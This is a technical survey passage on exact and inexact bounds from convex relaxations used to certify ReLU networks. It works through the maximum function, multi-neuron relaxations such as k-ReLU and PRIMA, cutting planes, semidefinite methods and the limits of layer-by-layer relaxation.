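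An example is the function ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 between 0 and 1 and has slope −1 to the left of that interval and 1 to the right. It has two kinks, so it has four encodings of this kind. Its true range on [−1, 2] is [0, 1].

| Encoding | DeepPoly lower bound, slope 0 | Triangle lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 0 |
| −x + ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) | −2 | 0 |
| x − 1 + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x) | −2 | 0 |
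| −1 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) | −1 | 0 |

The upper bound is exactly 1 in all eight cases. Only in the first encoding do both ReLUs open away from the flat piece.

If the function has a single lowest point instead of a flat piece, one ReLU at that point isn't enough for DeepPoly to give exact bounds. An example is −x + 2ReLU(x), which equals |x|. Using two ReLUs there, one active on each side, fixes this, as if the point were a flat piece of width zero. For |x|, this gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

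Theorem 11 combines these cases. Among one-hidden-layer networks without a separate linear term, exactly one encoding of a given convex function has exact bounds under DeepPoly with slope 0. That encoding has n − 1 ReLUs if the function has a flat piece and n otherwise. For a function with ten kinks, the triangle relaxation is exact for all 1,024 sign choices. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with a tighter relaxation might benefit from this larger choice of networks, but they did not test this in training experiments.

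### Functions with convex and concave kinks

The argument about chords fails when some ReLUs have positive weights and others negative ones, because the relaxation may then combine the upper edge of one triangle with the lower edge of another. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a minimal case, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. The network always outputs 0, but at x = 0 each triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.5, so the relaxed output can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5.

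This also happens when the function isn't trivial. The network

x − 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2)

rises from 0 to 1 on [0, 1], falls back to 0 at x = 2 and rises to 1 again at x = 3. Its true range on [0, 3] is [0, 1]. At x = 1, the upper edge for ReLU(x − 2) permits 1/3 although the true value is 0, and the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. A similar calculation at x = 2 gives a lower bound of −2/3.

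A multi-neuron relaxation avoids the problem by taking the convex hull of all combinations of the input and the hidden layer's ReLU outputs that can occur together. The network's output is a linear function of these values, so its minimum and maximum on the hull are the true ones. One hidden layer can encode any piecewise linear function of one variable, so every such function has a network that this relaxation bounds exactly. Computing the hull can take a long time if the layer has many neurons.

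No later paper appears to have settled the question for DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation. The bounds [−2/3, 5/3] apply to one network, and another encoding of the same function might have exact bounds. Mao and colleagues write that single-neuron relaxations limit exactly bounded networks to piecewise linear functions of one variable. The theorems they cite prove that the monotone, convex and concave functions of this kind have exact encodings, but don't cover the others.

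A proof that some function of one variable has no exact encoding would have to use fairly long intervals. On a short enough interval, such a function has at most one kink, so it is convex or concave there and has an exact encoding. The impossibility proof for the maximum uses only very small boxes, so the same approach can't work for functions of one variable.

### What changes with two variables

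Some functions of several variables have exact encodings. In a single neuron ReLU(w·x + b), the affine layer maps a box exactly onto an interval, and IBP and the triangle relaxation both give the ReLU's exact range on that interval. A sum such as |x| + |y| also has an exact encoding for the triangle relaxation, because x and y vary independently on a box and the bounds for the two terms add.

The maximum combines two such functions:

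max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

The triangle relaxation can bound each term exactly on every box. On the unit square, the first term is largest at x = y = 1, where it equals 1, and the second is largest at the corners where one input is 1 and the other is 0, where it equals 1/2. No point of the square achieves both values, but the relaxation adds them, giving an upper bound of 3/2. Baader and colleagues prove that no other network for the maximum avoids this problem on every box.

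The maximum of x and y is easy to compute with one ReLU, as y + ReLU(x − y). Its exact range on any box is also easy to find, because its smallest value is at the corner where both inputs are smallest and its largest is at the corner where both are largest. The function is convex and monotone in each variable, so the theorem also shows that the triangle relaxation can't exactly certify some monotone convex functions of two variables, although even IBP can exactly certify every monotone function of one variable.

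ReLU networks can compute every piecewise linear function exactly. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) explains that finding the number of hidden layers needed reduces to studying maximum functions. These functions are the worst case for depth when width is unlimited.

### Why no network for the maximum has exact bounds

Suppose a finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) at every point of the unit square. Then the triangle relaxation's upper bound is higher than the network's true maximum on some small square inside it.

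**1. Choosing a point on the diagonal.** The input of every neuron is a piecewise linear function of x and y. It changes slope or sign only along line segments, and a finite network has finitely many such segments. Some may lie along the diagonal x = y, and each of the others meets it in at most one point. We can therefore choose a point p = (t, t) inside the unit square that lies on none of these other segments.

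Near p, there are then two kinds of neuron:

- The neuron's input is not 0 at p. It keeps the same sign in a neighbourhood of p.
- The neuron's input is 0 at p. It is then 0 along the whole diagonal near p, because otherwise the diagonal would cross a line of sign changes there. It is also linear on each side of the diagonal, so it depends only on the difference z = x − y.

The intervals that the triangle relaxation computes shrink to single values as the box shrinks to a point. On a small enough square [t, t + s]², the relaxation therefore also treats as stable every neuron whose input is nonzero at p.

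**2. Remove the stable neurons.** A stable ReLU is linear on the small square, so one can merge it into the affine layers without changing the bounds. The inputs of the remaining neurons depend only on z. On the small square, the network then has the form

b + wₓx + w_y y + N(x − y),

where N is a smaller network with the single input z. N may still have many neurons and layers.

**3. The rest collapses to one ReLU.** All the kinks of N are at z = 0, so N computes γz + αReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α. For example, ReLU(2ReLU(z) − z) computes |z|, which also equals −z + 2ReLU(z). Baader and colleagues replace sums and nested ReLUs with this form, one layer at a time, and show that no replacement makes the triangle bounds looser.

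The same conclusion follows from considering N as a whole. A function with a single kink is convex or concave, so the triangle relaxation of γz + αReLU(z) is the convex hull of its graph. Any convex relaxation of N must contain the same graph, and therefore its hull. So if the bounds for the network with one ReLU are inexact, the bounds for N must be too.

**4. Work out the remaining constants.** After merging γz into the affine part, the simplified network is

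b + wₓx + w_y y + αReLU(x − y).

The expression must equal y wherever x < y on the small square, so b = 0, wₓ = 0 and w_y = 1. It must equal x wherever x > y, so α = 1. It must therefore be y + ReLU(x − y).

On the unit square, the triangle upper bound for this network is 3/2, while the true maximum is 1. Shifting and rescaling the square to [t, t + s]² gives an upper bound of t + 3s/2 and a true maximum of t + s, which completes the proof.

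Whatever the original network's depth, width and weights, its triangle bound on the small square is too high by at least s/2. IBP and DeepPoly also fail on that square, since their bounds are no tighter than the triangle bound. How small the square must be depends on the network, because more neurons can add more lines that cross the diagonal.

### Other functions and other regions

The same reduction rules out exact certification for other functions besides the maximum. Near a convex kink along a line, a function of two variables can be written as a linear part plus a multiple of |w·x|, where w·x is 0 on the kink. On a small square centred on the kink, the triangle upper bound adds the largest values of the two parts, so it can be exact only if both parts reach their largest values at the same corner.

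For ReLU(x + y) on [−1, 1]², the parts are (x + y)/2 and |x + y|/2, and both reach their maximum at the corner (1, 1). For max(x, y), the linear part is largest at (1, 1), while |x − y|/2 is largest at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The upper bound for max(x, −y) fails in the same way, with one coordinate reversed. For min(x, y), whose kink is concave, the lower bound fails instead. The maximum of more than two inputs has no exact encoding either, because it reduces to the maximum of two when the others are fixed at small values. Baader and colleagues state their theorem only for max(x, y), but the other cases follow from the same argument.

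Robustness specifications sometimes use regions other than boxes, such as all inputs within a given Euclidean distance of an image. The appendix to the published paper by Baader and colleagues considers such regions for networks with one ReLU. On the disc of radius 1/2 around (1/2, 1/2), the true maximum of max(x, y) is 1, while the triangle upper bound is (1 + √2)/2, about 1.21.

On the diamond |x − 1/2| + |y − 1/2| ≤ 1/2, by contrast, the triangle upper bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is exactly 1. The diamond's sides are parallel to the two diagonals, so x + y and x − y vary independently on it. The two parts of the maximum, (x + y)/2 and |x − y|/2, can therefore reach their largest values at the same point. Rotating the function by 45 degrees makes the bound loose again, and the appendix uses this rotated maximum as its example for diamonds.

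### Exact on one square, loose on smaller ones

The theorem would be false if it required exact bounds on only one chosen box. On [0, 1]², even IBP gives exact bounds for the clipped network from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − (y + ReLU(x − y))), because the clip caps the upper bound at 1, which is the true maximum on that box.

On the smaller squares [0, s]², the true maximum is s, but the clip still stops the bound only at 1. The following upper bounds come from applying the definitions directly:

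| s | True maximum | Without the clip, triangle | With the clip, IBP | With the clip, triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.15 |

For s up to 2/3, the clip does not change the triangle bound, because the relaxed value of y + ReLU(x − y) stays at or below 1. The outer ReLU is therefore stable and can be removed. This applies the second step of the proof to a particular network.

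The same trick works for every piecewise linear function on any single box. One takes a network that computes the function and clips its output to the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. The clipping never changes the output there, and it keeps IBP's bounds within those two limits.

Mao and colleagues use such a clip to prove that every piecewise linear function has an encoding with exact bounds under a strong multi-neuron relaxation, and they contrast this with the impossibility result for the maximum. But they choose the network after fixing one input region, whereas Baader and colleagues require one network to have exact bounds on all boxes. With clipping, IBP is also exact on a single fixed box, so this comparison alone doesn't show that multi-neuron relaxations are more powerful.

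### Why the error can still be arbitrarily small

On [0, s]², the triangle upper bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is too high by s/2. This is half the width of the true range, so shrinking the square reduces the absolute error but not the relative error. For a tolerance ε, the bound is good enough on every square with sides of at most 2ε, so a different network only has to do better on larger boxes.

The approximation theorem provides such a network for any tolerance. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility proof. The proof guarantees an error of s/2 on some small square, but it gives no minimum value of s that holds for all networks. The squares the proof applies to can become smaller as the network grows.

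The network doesn't even have to give up computing the maximum exactly. This follows from combining the approximation theorem with a clip, a construction that Baader and colleagues do not discuss. Let m be the network y + ReLU(x − y), and let g be a network from the approximation theorem whose IBP bounds are within δ of the true range of the maximum on every box. Now consider

g + clip(m − g),

where the clip replaces values below −δ by −δ and values above δ by δ. At every input, g is within δ of the maximum, so m − g already lies between −δ and δ. The clip leaves it unchanged, and the output is g + m − g = m, the exact maximum.

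A clipped step with its output shifted down by δ performs this clip, and its IBP range stays within [−δ, δ] however loose the bounds on m − g are. The IBP bounds on the output are therefore at most δ wider on each side than those of g, so they are within 2δ of the true minimum and maximum on every box. The same construction works for any continuous piecewise linear function on a box, with a suitable network in place of m.

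For this network, the squares in the impossibility proof can have sides of at most 4δ, because the error on a square of side s is at least s/2 and at most 2δ. But the network contains all of g, which can need a huge number of neurons when there are many inputs.

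## Relaxing several inputs or neurons together

The impossibility theorem for the maximum applies to relaxations that constrain each ReLU only through its scalar input. If a relaxation can also use x and y separately, the simple network y + ReLU(x − y) has exact bounds on every box. Several certifiers gain precision by constraining more variables at once. The number of exact constraints usually grows exponentially, so each method has its own way of keeping them manageable.

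### Exact bounds for the maximum

Let z = ReLU(x − y) on the unit square. Then z is 1 at the corner (1, 0) and 0 at the other three. Every point of the square is a weighted average of the corners, and a convex relaxation must allow z to be the same weighted average of the corner values. The largest z it must allow at (x, y) is therefore the largest weight that the corner (1, 0) can have in an average that gives (x, y).

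That weight is at most x, the total weight of the two corners whose first coordinate is 1. It is also at most 1 − y, the total weight of the two corners whose second coordinate is 0. The smaller of the two limits is always attainable, so the tightest concave upper bound on ReLU(x − y) over the square is min(x, 1 − y). The network's output is then at most

y + min(x, 1 − y) = min(x + y, 1) ≤ 1,

which is exact. At (1, 1), where the triangle allows z = 0.5, the joint bound allows only z = 0.

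The same network also has exact bounds on every other box. The relaxation is the convex hull of all points (x, y, z) with (x, y) in the box and z = ReLU(x − y). The output y + z is linear in x, y and z, so its minimum and maximum over the hull equal the network's true minimum and maximum over the box. For example, on the small squares [0, s]², where the clipped network from earlier had loose bounds, the joint bound is z ≤ min(x, s − y), so the output is at most s.

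### One ReLU with all of its inputs

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found the convex hull for any single ReLU whose inputs x₁, …, xₙ range over a box. Let v = w·x + b be the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and let z be its output. The lower side of the hull consists of the triangle's two inequalities, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ v, but the upper side can have many more inequalities.

Call the end of an input's interval that makes v smaller its low end, and the other its high end. Each upper inequality comes from a set I of inputs and one further input h. With the inputs in I at their low ends and all others at their high ends, v must be at least 0. If h also moves to its low end, v must become negative. Writing ℓ(I) for the value of v before h moves, the inequality is

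z ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − lowᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (xₕ − lowₕ)/(highₕ − lowₕ), with the sum over all i in I.

For x − y on the unit square, the low end of x is 0 and the low end of y is 1. Taking I = {x} and h = y gives z ≤ x, and taking I = {y} and h = x gives z ≤ 1 − y.

An unstable neuron with d nonzero weights has at least d of these inequalities and at most ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ inputs out of d. Some neurons reach this upper limit, which is 2 for two inputs, 1,260 for ten and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

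A certifier can add these inequalities only as needed. It solves the linear program with the triangle alone, looks for an inequality that the solution violates, adds it and solves again. To find the most violated one, it computes each input's position between its low and high ends as a fraction from 0 to 1, and sorts the inputs by this fraction. It then adds inputs to I in increasing order as long as v stays at or above 0 in the calculation of ℓ(I). The input that would make v negative is h. Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps, and a refined version takes time proportional to n.

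In the example, the triangle's worst point is x = y = 1 with z = 0.5. The fraction is 0 for y and 1 for x, so y enters I first and x becomes h. The resulting inequality, z ≤ 1 − y, forces z to be 0 at this point.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two certifiers on this search. OptC2V adds violated inequalities to the linear programs for hidden neurons and outputs, in three rounds. FastC2V works without a linear programming solver. It runs DeepPoly's back-substitution, reconstructs the values of all neurons at the worst point, and replaces a neuron's upper line with a violated inequality if it finds one. For the maximum, it would replace (v + 1)/2 with 1 − y, and the next substitution would give y + 1 − y = 1.

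The hull is exact only for a box of inputs, and a neuron's inputs can depend on each other. Consider the maximum of three numbers on the unit cube, computed as

w + ReLU(y + ReLU(x − y) − w).

The outer ReLU takes y and ReLU(x − y) as separate inputs. The box allows both to be 1, although their sum never exceeds 1, so the upper bound on the output is 1.5. If the network first passes y + ReLU(x − y) through an additional ReLU, which changes nothing because the sum is never negative, the outer ReLU takes a single input with the interval [0, 1], and the bound is exactly 1. Mao and colleagues use the same nesting to show that a joint relaxation can exactly bound a network that computes the maximum of any number of inputs on the unit cube. Their relaxation handles one ReLU per layer together with all of that layer's inputs.

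### Two meanings of "single-neuron"

The relaxation that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call "single-neuron" counts as multi-neuron for Baader and colleagues, because it considers several inputs jointly.

The impossibility theorem, which says that no single-neuron relaxation can exactly bound any network that computes the maximum, holds only if each ReLU is relaxed as a function of its one scalar input. Under the definition used by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues, y + ReLU(x − y) is a counterexample.

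### Groups of neurons in one layer

A different approach constrains the outputs of several ReLUs together. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, k-ReLU, where k is the number of ReLUs in a group.

Their example uses the two neurons that appeared earlier, whose inputs v₁ = x₁ + x₂ and v₂ = x₁ − x₂ always lie in a diamond. For the outputs z₁ and z₂, the convex hull over the diamond includes the inequality

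2z₁ + 2z₂ − v₁ − v₂ ≤ 2.

Since v₁ + v₂ = 2x₁, we have z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ ≤ 2. This bound equals the true maximum, whereas the triangle relaxation gave a bound of 3.

For each group, the method works as follows:

1. It bounds every sum of the group's inputs with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, using DeepPoly. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, which for k = 2 describe an octagon or a simpler shape such as the diamond.
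2. It splits this region into up to 2ᵏ pieces according to the signs of the inputs. On each piece every ReLU is linear.
3. It computes the convex hull of all the pieces, in a space with one dimension for each input and each output of the group.
4. It adds the hull's inequalities to the linear program for the network.

The third step limits the group size, because the computation it requires can grow exponentially with k. For groups of five, Singh, Ganvir and colleagues therefore computed the hulls of all subgroups of three and combined their inequalities.

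For y + ReLU(x − y), k-ReLU doesn't help at all. The method groups only unstable neurons, and this network has just one. Its constraints involve only that neuron's output and its scalar input, so they are the triangle's, and the upper bound stays at 1.5 for every k. In other networks the advantage is reversed, as a direct calculation shows:

| Network | Inputs | True range | Triangle | One ReLU with all its inputs | 2-ReLU |
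|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y + ReLU(x − y) | [0, 1]² | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] | [0, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | [−1, 1]² | [0, 2] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) | [−1, 1] | 0 | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 |

In the last network each ReLU has only one input, so the hull over all inputs is just the triangle. 2-ReLU also uses the fact that the two inputs are equal, which implies that the outputs are equal too.

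Singh, Ganvir and colleagues measured the gain on an MNIST network with layers of 200 neurons at ε = 0.015. The box around the network's outputs had a volume of 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with k = 1, 5.1 × 10⁷ with k = 2 and 3.0 × 10⁵ with k = 3. The drop is so large partly because the box has ten dimensions, one for each digit. The interval for each class score is on average about eight times narrower with k = 3 than with k = 1.

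On a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.12, the method verified 35 of the first 100 images, compared with 20 for k = 1, the triangle relaxation. Both runs used DeepPoly's intervals for this network's hidden neurons, so the triangle might verify more than 20 images with tighter intervals.

### Approximate hulls and overlapping groups

*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) made the group approach much faster by approximating the hulls instead of computing them exactly. The method splits a group's region by the sign of one input after another. It then merges the pieces in pairs, adding one output variable at each merge, so most of the hull computations take place in fewer dimensions. The approximate hull algorithm used for merging is exact in up to three dimensions and runs in polynomial time in the worst case. The approximate hull always contains the exact one, so the bounds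 stay sound.

For a group of four ReLUs, computing the exact convex hull takes several minutes, while computing PRIMA's approximation takes less than 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues found it best to use the time saved for more groups rather than larger ones. In k-ReLU each neuron belongs to one group, while PRIMA uses many overlapping groups of three.

PRIMA also handles activations with no linear pieces, such as tanh and the sigmoid. On a tanh network with layers of 100 neurons at ε = 0.006, it verified 61 of 100 MNIST images, compared with 38 for DeepPoly. It took an average of 72.5 seconds per image, up from 0.3 with DeepPoly.

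### Measured gains over the triangle

Tjandraatmadja, Singh, Müller and their colleagues tested the same four ReLU networks on the first 1,000 test images. The table gives the number of images verified and, in brackets, the average time per image in seconds. The first two columns cover fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training. The other two cover convolutional networks, one trained against relaxed bounds with DiffAI and one trained on PGD attacks.

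| Method | 5 × 100, ε = 0.026 | 8 × 200, ε = 0.015 | MNIST, DiffAI, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7) | 259 (5.6) | 652 (7.4) | 359 (2.8) |
| Triangle | 201 (51) | 307 (2,825) | 743 (25) | 373 (38) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7) | 392 (57) | 691 (16) | 390 (15) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137) | 528 (3,451) | 771 (102) | 398 (105) |
| k-ReLU | 441 (307) | 506 (464) | 736 (40) | 399 (86) |
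| PRIMA | 510 (159) | 624 (395) | 775 (11) | 446 (13) |
| Not broken by attack | 842 | 911 | 804 | 482 |

The triangle row follows the LP-ALL procedure, so it represents the limit for relaxations based on scalar inputs. A single well-chosen upper line can outperform the full triangle. FastC2V does so on three of the four networks without solving a linear program, and it is about 50 times faster on the 8 × 200 network.

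On the 5 × 100 network, PRIMA verified 309 more images than the triangle relaxation, closing almost half of the gap to the 842 images that survived the attack. On the DiffAI network, where the triangle relaxation already verified close to the number of images that survived the attack, PRIMA verified only 32 more.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the relaxations. For the fully connected networks, k-ReLU and PRIMA also used an exact integer encoding to tighten the intervals in the second ReLU layer, and PRIMA encoded some late neurons of the convolutional networks exactly. OptC2V did neither. The times come from different computers. Implementation details also affect the results. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues report 711 verified images for DeepPoly on the DiffAI network, while Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report 652, a difference larger than FastC2V's gain on this network.

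### Cuts across layers

All the constraints so far involve one layer of ReLUs and the values that enter it. Cutting planes, which come from mixed-integer programming, can combine the inputs, outputs and MILP switches of neurons in any layers. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear inequality that holds for every solution whose switches are all 0 or 1 but excludes some solutions with fractional switches. The inequalities z ≤ x and z ≤ 1 − y are simple cuts for the maximum.

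*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed how to use arbitrary cuts without a linear programming solver. Its method, GCP-CROWN, extends the back-substitution of α-CROWN and β-CROWN. It gives each cut a multiplier β ≥ 0 and tunes the multipliers the same way α-CROWN tunes its slopes.

For the maximum, take the cut z ≤ 1 − y. Since 1 − y − z is never negative on true solutions, the output satisfies

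y + z ≤ y + z + β(1 − y − z) = β + (1 − β)(y + z).

The triangle relaxation bounds y + z by 1.5, so the bound with the cut is 1.5 − 0.5β for β between 0 and 1. It reaches the exact value of 1 at β = 1.

The method still needs a source of good cuts. Zhang and colleagues took them from CPLEX, a commercial integer programming solver, with its case splitting turned off. CPLEX ran on CPUs while bound propagation ran on the GPU, and the verifier added new cuts as they arrived. CPLEX found cuts that involve several layers, which the earlier joint relaxations can't express.

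GCP-CROWN works inside a complete verifier that also splits neurons into cases, so its results reflect both the relaxation and the splitting. The number of cases gives some indication of how much the cuts help. On a benchmark with 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN averaged about 208,000 cases per property for one network, while GCP-CROWN averaged about 2,600. The average time fell from 118 to 4 seconds. On the deepest network, GCP-CROWN needed more cases than β-CROWN (111 compared with 41) but was still slightly faster.

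On a CIFAR-10 network trained on a mix of normal and attacked images, with ε = 2/255, GCP-CROWN verified 47.5% of 200 images in an average of 29 seconds, compared with 41.5% in 50 seconds for β-CROWN. An attack showed that at most 53% could be robust. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) builds on this work by deriving cuts from the case splitting.

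### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations use quadratic constraints in place of the linear inequalities above. The output z of a ReLU with input v is the only number that satisfies

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0.

The last condition makes z equal to 0 or v, and the other two make it the larger of the two. A quadratic inequality can also describe an interval, since x lies in [0, 1] exactly when x² ≤ x.

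The relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and arranges these in a matrix, together with the original variables and the number 1. A matrix of true products is always positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The relaxation keeps this condition, which is convex, and drops the requirement that the entries be true products. Each matrix it allows consists of averages of products over some collection of points, so the constraints only have to hold on average over those points.

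The network y + ReLU(x − y) has a maximum of 1 on the unit square, but the semidefinite relaxation gives a higher bound. It allows the points (1.207, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.207) with equal weight, even though both lie outside the square, because the average of x² equals the average of x and the same is true for y. The network outputs 1.207 at both points. A direct calculation confirms that the semidefinite upper bound is (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207, compared with 1.5 for the triangle relaxation.

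For a single ReLU with an input range of [−1, 3], the semidefinite relaxation is looser than the triangle relaxation. At v = 0, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.75, while the semidefinite relaxation allows √3/2, about 0.87, by averaging over the inputs √3 and −√3. A certifier can impose both sets of constraints, since both are sound.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, proposed a semidefinite relaxation that applies to any ReLU network. They report meaningful robustness guarantees for three networks that were not trained with this relaxation in mind. Earlier relaxations tended to be loose on such networks.

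The main obstacle is computation. For a network with 6,244 neurons, a matrix with a row and a column for every neuron has about 39 million entries. Zhang and colleagues list results for SDP-FO, a solver from 2020 designed to make such relaxations scale. On the CIFAR-10 network of this size, which had mixed training, SDP-FO verified 39.6% of the images and took more than 25 hours per image. PRIMA verified 37.5% in an average of 34 seconds per image. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, SDP-FO verified 43.4% in more than 20 hours per image, and PRIMA verified 44.5% in 136 seconds.

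## Why joint relaxations are still incomplete

The joint relaxations described so far use only some of the valid constraints, because finding all of them takes too long. But even with unlimited computing time, every relaxation that treats all neurons of a layer together is inexact on some network. Mao and colleagues prove this in a paper that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In the first version, a preprint from October 2024, they had claimed to prove that such relaxations could give exact bounds on every network. They withdrew that claim in a second version from January 2025.

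### The tightest relaxation of a single layer

Mao and colleagues count affine layers and ReLU layers separately, and they write P₁ for the tightest convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time. It starts from the input region, which can be a box or any other convex polytope, meaning a bounded region described by finitely many linear inequalities. For each layer f, it then does the following:

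1. It takes the convex set S of values that it still considers possible for the layer's inputs.
2. It forms the convex hull of all pairs (s, f(s)) with s in S.
3. It passes the outputs that occur in this hull to the next layer, as the new set S.

This process is exact for an affine layer, because the pairs already form a convex set. For a ReLU layer, the hull covers all neurons jointly, so P₁ is at least as tight as the triangle relaxation, k-ReLU and PRIMA.

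P₁ is exact on every network with one hidden layer. The affine layer maps the input polytope exactly onto another polytope, and P₁ takes the convex hull of the true ReLU outputs over it. The network's output is a linear function of the ReLU outputs, so taking the hull doesn't change its minimum or maximum.

Froese and colleagues proved that exact verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, so computing the bounds of P₁ is coNP-hard too. P₁ is therefore a theoretical benchmark, and no practical certifier computes it in full for large layers. If P₁ fails on a network, every weaker layer-by-layer relaxation also fails.

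### A network with two hidden layers

The smallest depth at which P₁ can fail is two hidden layers, and the main example of Mao and colleagues has exactly that. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1]. An affine layer and a ReLU layer turn them into two values u₁ and u₂, and the rest of the network computes

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|.

One choice of the first affine layer that produces the example is

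v₁ = (−x₁ − 3x₂)/2 and v₂ = (−x₁ + 3x₂)/2, with u = ReLU(v).

| x | v | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | 2 |

The sum v₁ + v₂ equals −x₁, so it never exceeds 1. When both v₁ and v₂ are positive, u lies in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When v₂ is negative, the ReLU sets it to 0, so u lies on the horizontal axis, where u₁ can be as large as 2. Similarly, when v₁ is negative, u lies on the vertical axis, where u₂ can be as large as 2. The set of possible values of u is thus the triangle with two segments attached, one from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and one from (0, 1) to (0, 2).

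On the triangle, y equals 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On either segment, y equals the nonzero coordinate, which is also at least 1. The network's true minimum is therefore 1.

The convex hull of this set is the larger triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). It contains (1, 1), the midpoint of (2, 0) and (0, 2), where y would be 0. No input produces u = (1, 1), but P₁ passes the entire hull to the next layer, so its lower bound on y is 0. If y − 1/2 were the margin of a classifier, the classifier would be robust on the whole box with a margin of at least 1/2, but P₁ would return a lower bound of −1/2.

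The second ReLU layer adds no looseness here. Because y is a sum of four ReLUs with positive weights, minimising y pushes each of them down to the lower edge of its relaxation, which is the ReLU itself. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) use a similar fact in *SART* to save binary switches in exact verification. A ReLU in the last hidden layer needs no switch if its weight has the right sign, but they prove that the earlier layers allow no such saving unless P = NP.

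The proof in the 2024 version relied on the claim that a ReLU layer maps every convex polytope to a convex polytope, namely the part of the original where all coordinates are non-negative. The example disproves this claim, because for the values of v above, that rule gives only the small triangle and misses both segments, including the real output (2, 0).

### From the example to a theorem

Two lemmas turn the example into a general result. Lemma 3.1 shows that P₁'s constraints on later layers never exclude a value that P₁ allows in an earlier hidden layer, even though constraints on later variables in a linear program can restrict earlier ones. P₁ builds the constraints for each later layer to be sound on the whole set of inputs that layer receives, so they permit at least the layer's true output for every value in that set. The constraints for the second half of the network therefore cannot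 exclude u = (1, 1).

Lemma 3.2 follows from this. Split a network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂, and let X be the input region. The set that P₁ passes from f₁ to f₂ is convex and contains every true output of f₁, so it contains the convex hull of f₁(X). At each point of this hull, the later constraints permit the true value of f₂. Hence

- the lower bound of P₁ is at most the minimum of f₂ on the hull of f₁(X), and
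- the upper bound is at least the maximum of f₂ there.

P₁ fails when the outputs of a network's first part form a non-convex set and the second part takes an extreme value in the gap between that set and its convex hull.

Theorem 3.3 says that this is possible on every input polytope and with an error as large as one likes. For any T > 0, some ReLU network has a P₁ lower bound that is too low by at least T, and another has an upper bound that is too high by at least T. The proof needs only one input. It first projects the region onto one coordinate and rescales that to x in [−1, 1], then sets u = (x + 1, ReLU(x)). The two ends of the interval give (0, 0) and (2, 1), so the hull contains their midpoint, (1, 0.5). The second part computes

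2T|u₁ − 1| + 2T|u₂ − 0.5|.

This is 0 at the midpoint. For actual inputs, it equals 2T(|x| + |ReLU(x) − 0.5|), which is at least T. Negating the output gives the network for the upper bound.

An unlimited absolute error is less serious than it sounds, because multiplying a network's output by 1,000 multiplies both the error and the true range by 1,000. Mao and colleagues therefore also prove, in their appendix, that the ratio of the computed range to the true range can be arbitrarily large.

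A small variation on their construction makes the true range a single point. For x in [−1, 1], let u = (ReLU(x), ReLU(1 − x)) and let the network output min(u₁, u₁ + u₂ − 1). If x is negative, u₁ is 0 and u₂ is more than 1, so the minimum is 0. Otherwise u₁ + u₂ is 1, so the minimum is again 0. But the ends of the interval give u = (0, 2) and u = (1, 0), and P₁'s convex relaxation also includes their midpoint, (0.5, 1), where the output would be 0.5. P₁ therefore can't prove an upper bound below 0.5, even though the network always outputs 0. P₁ doesn't have this problem with ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which has only one hidden layer.

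### Relaxations that span several layers

One remedy is to relax several layers at once. Mao and colleagues write Pᵣ for the relaxation that takes the convex hull over every r adjacent layers. Larger values of r give tighter bounds. The two-hidden-layer example has five layers: affine, ReLU, affine, ReLU, affine. P₃ bounds it exactly because one window of three adjacent layers covers both ReLU layers, which are the only nonlinear ones. For the same reason, a window from the first ReLU layer to the last gives exact bounds on any network.

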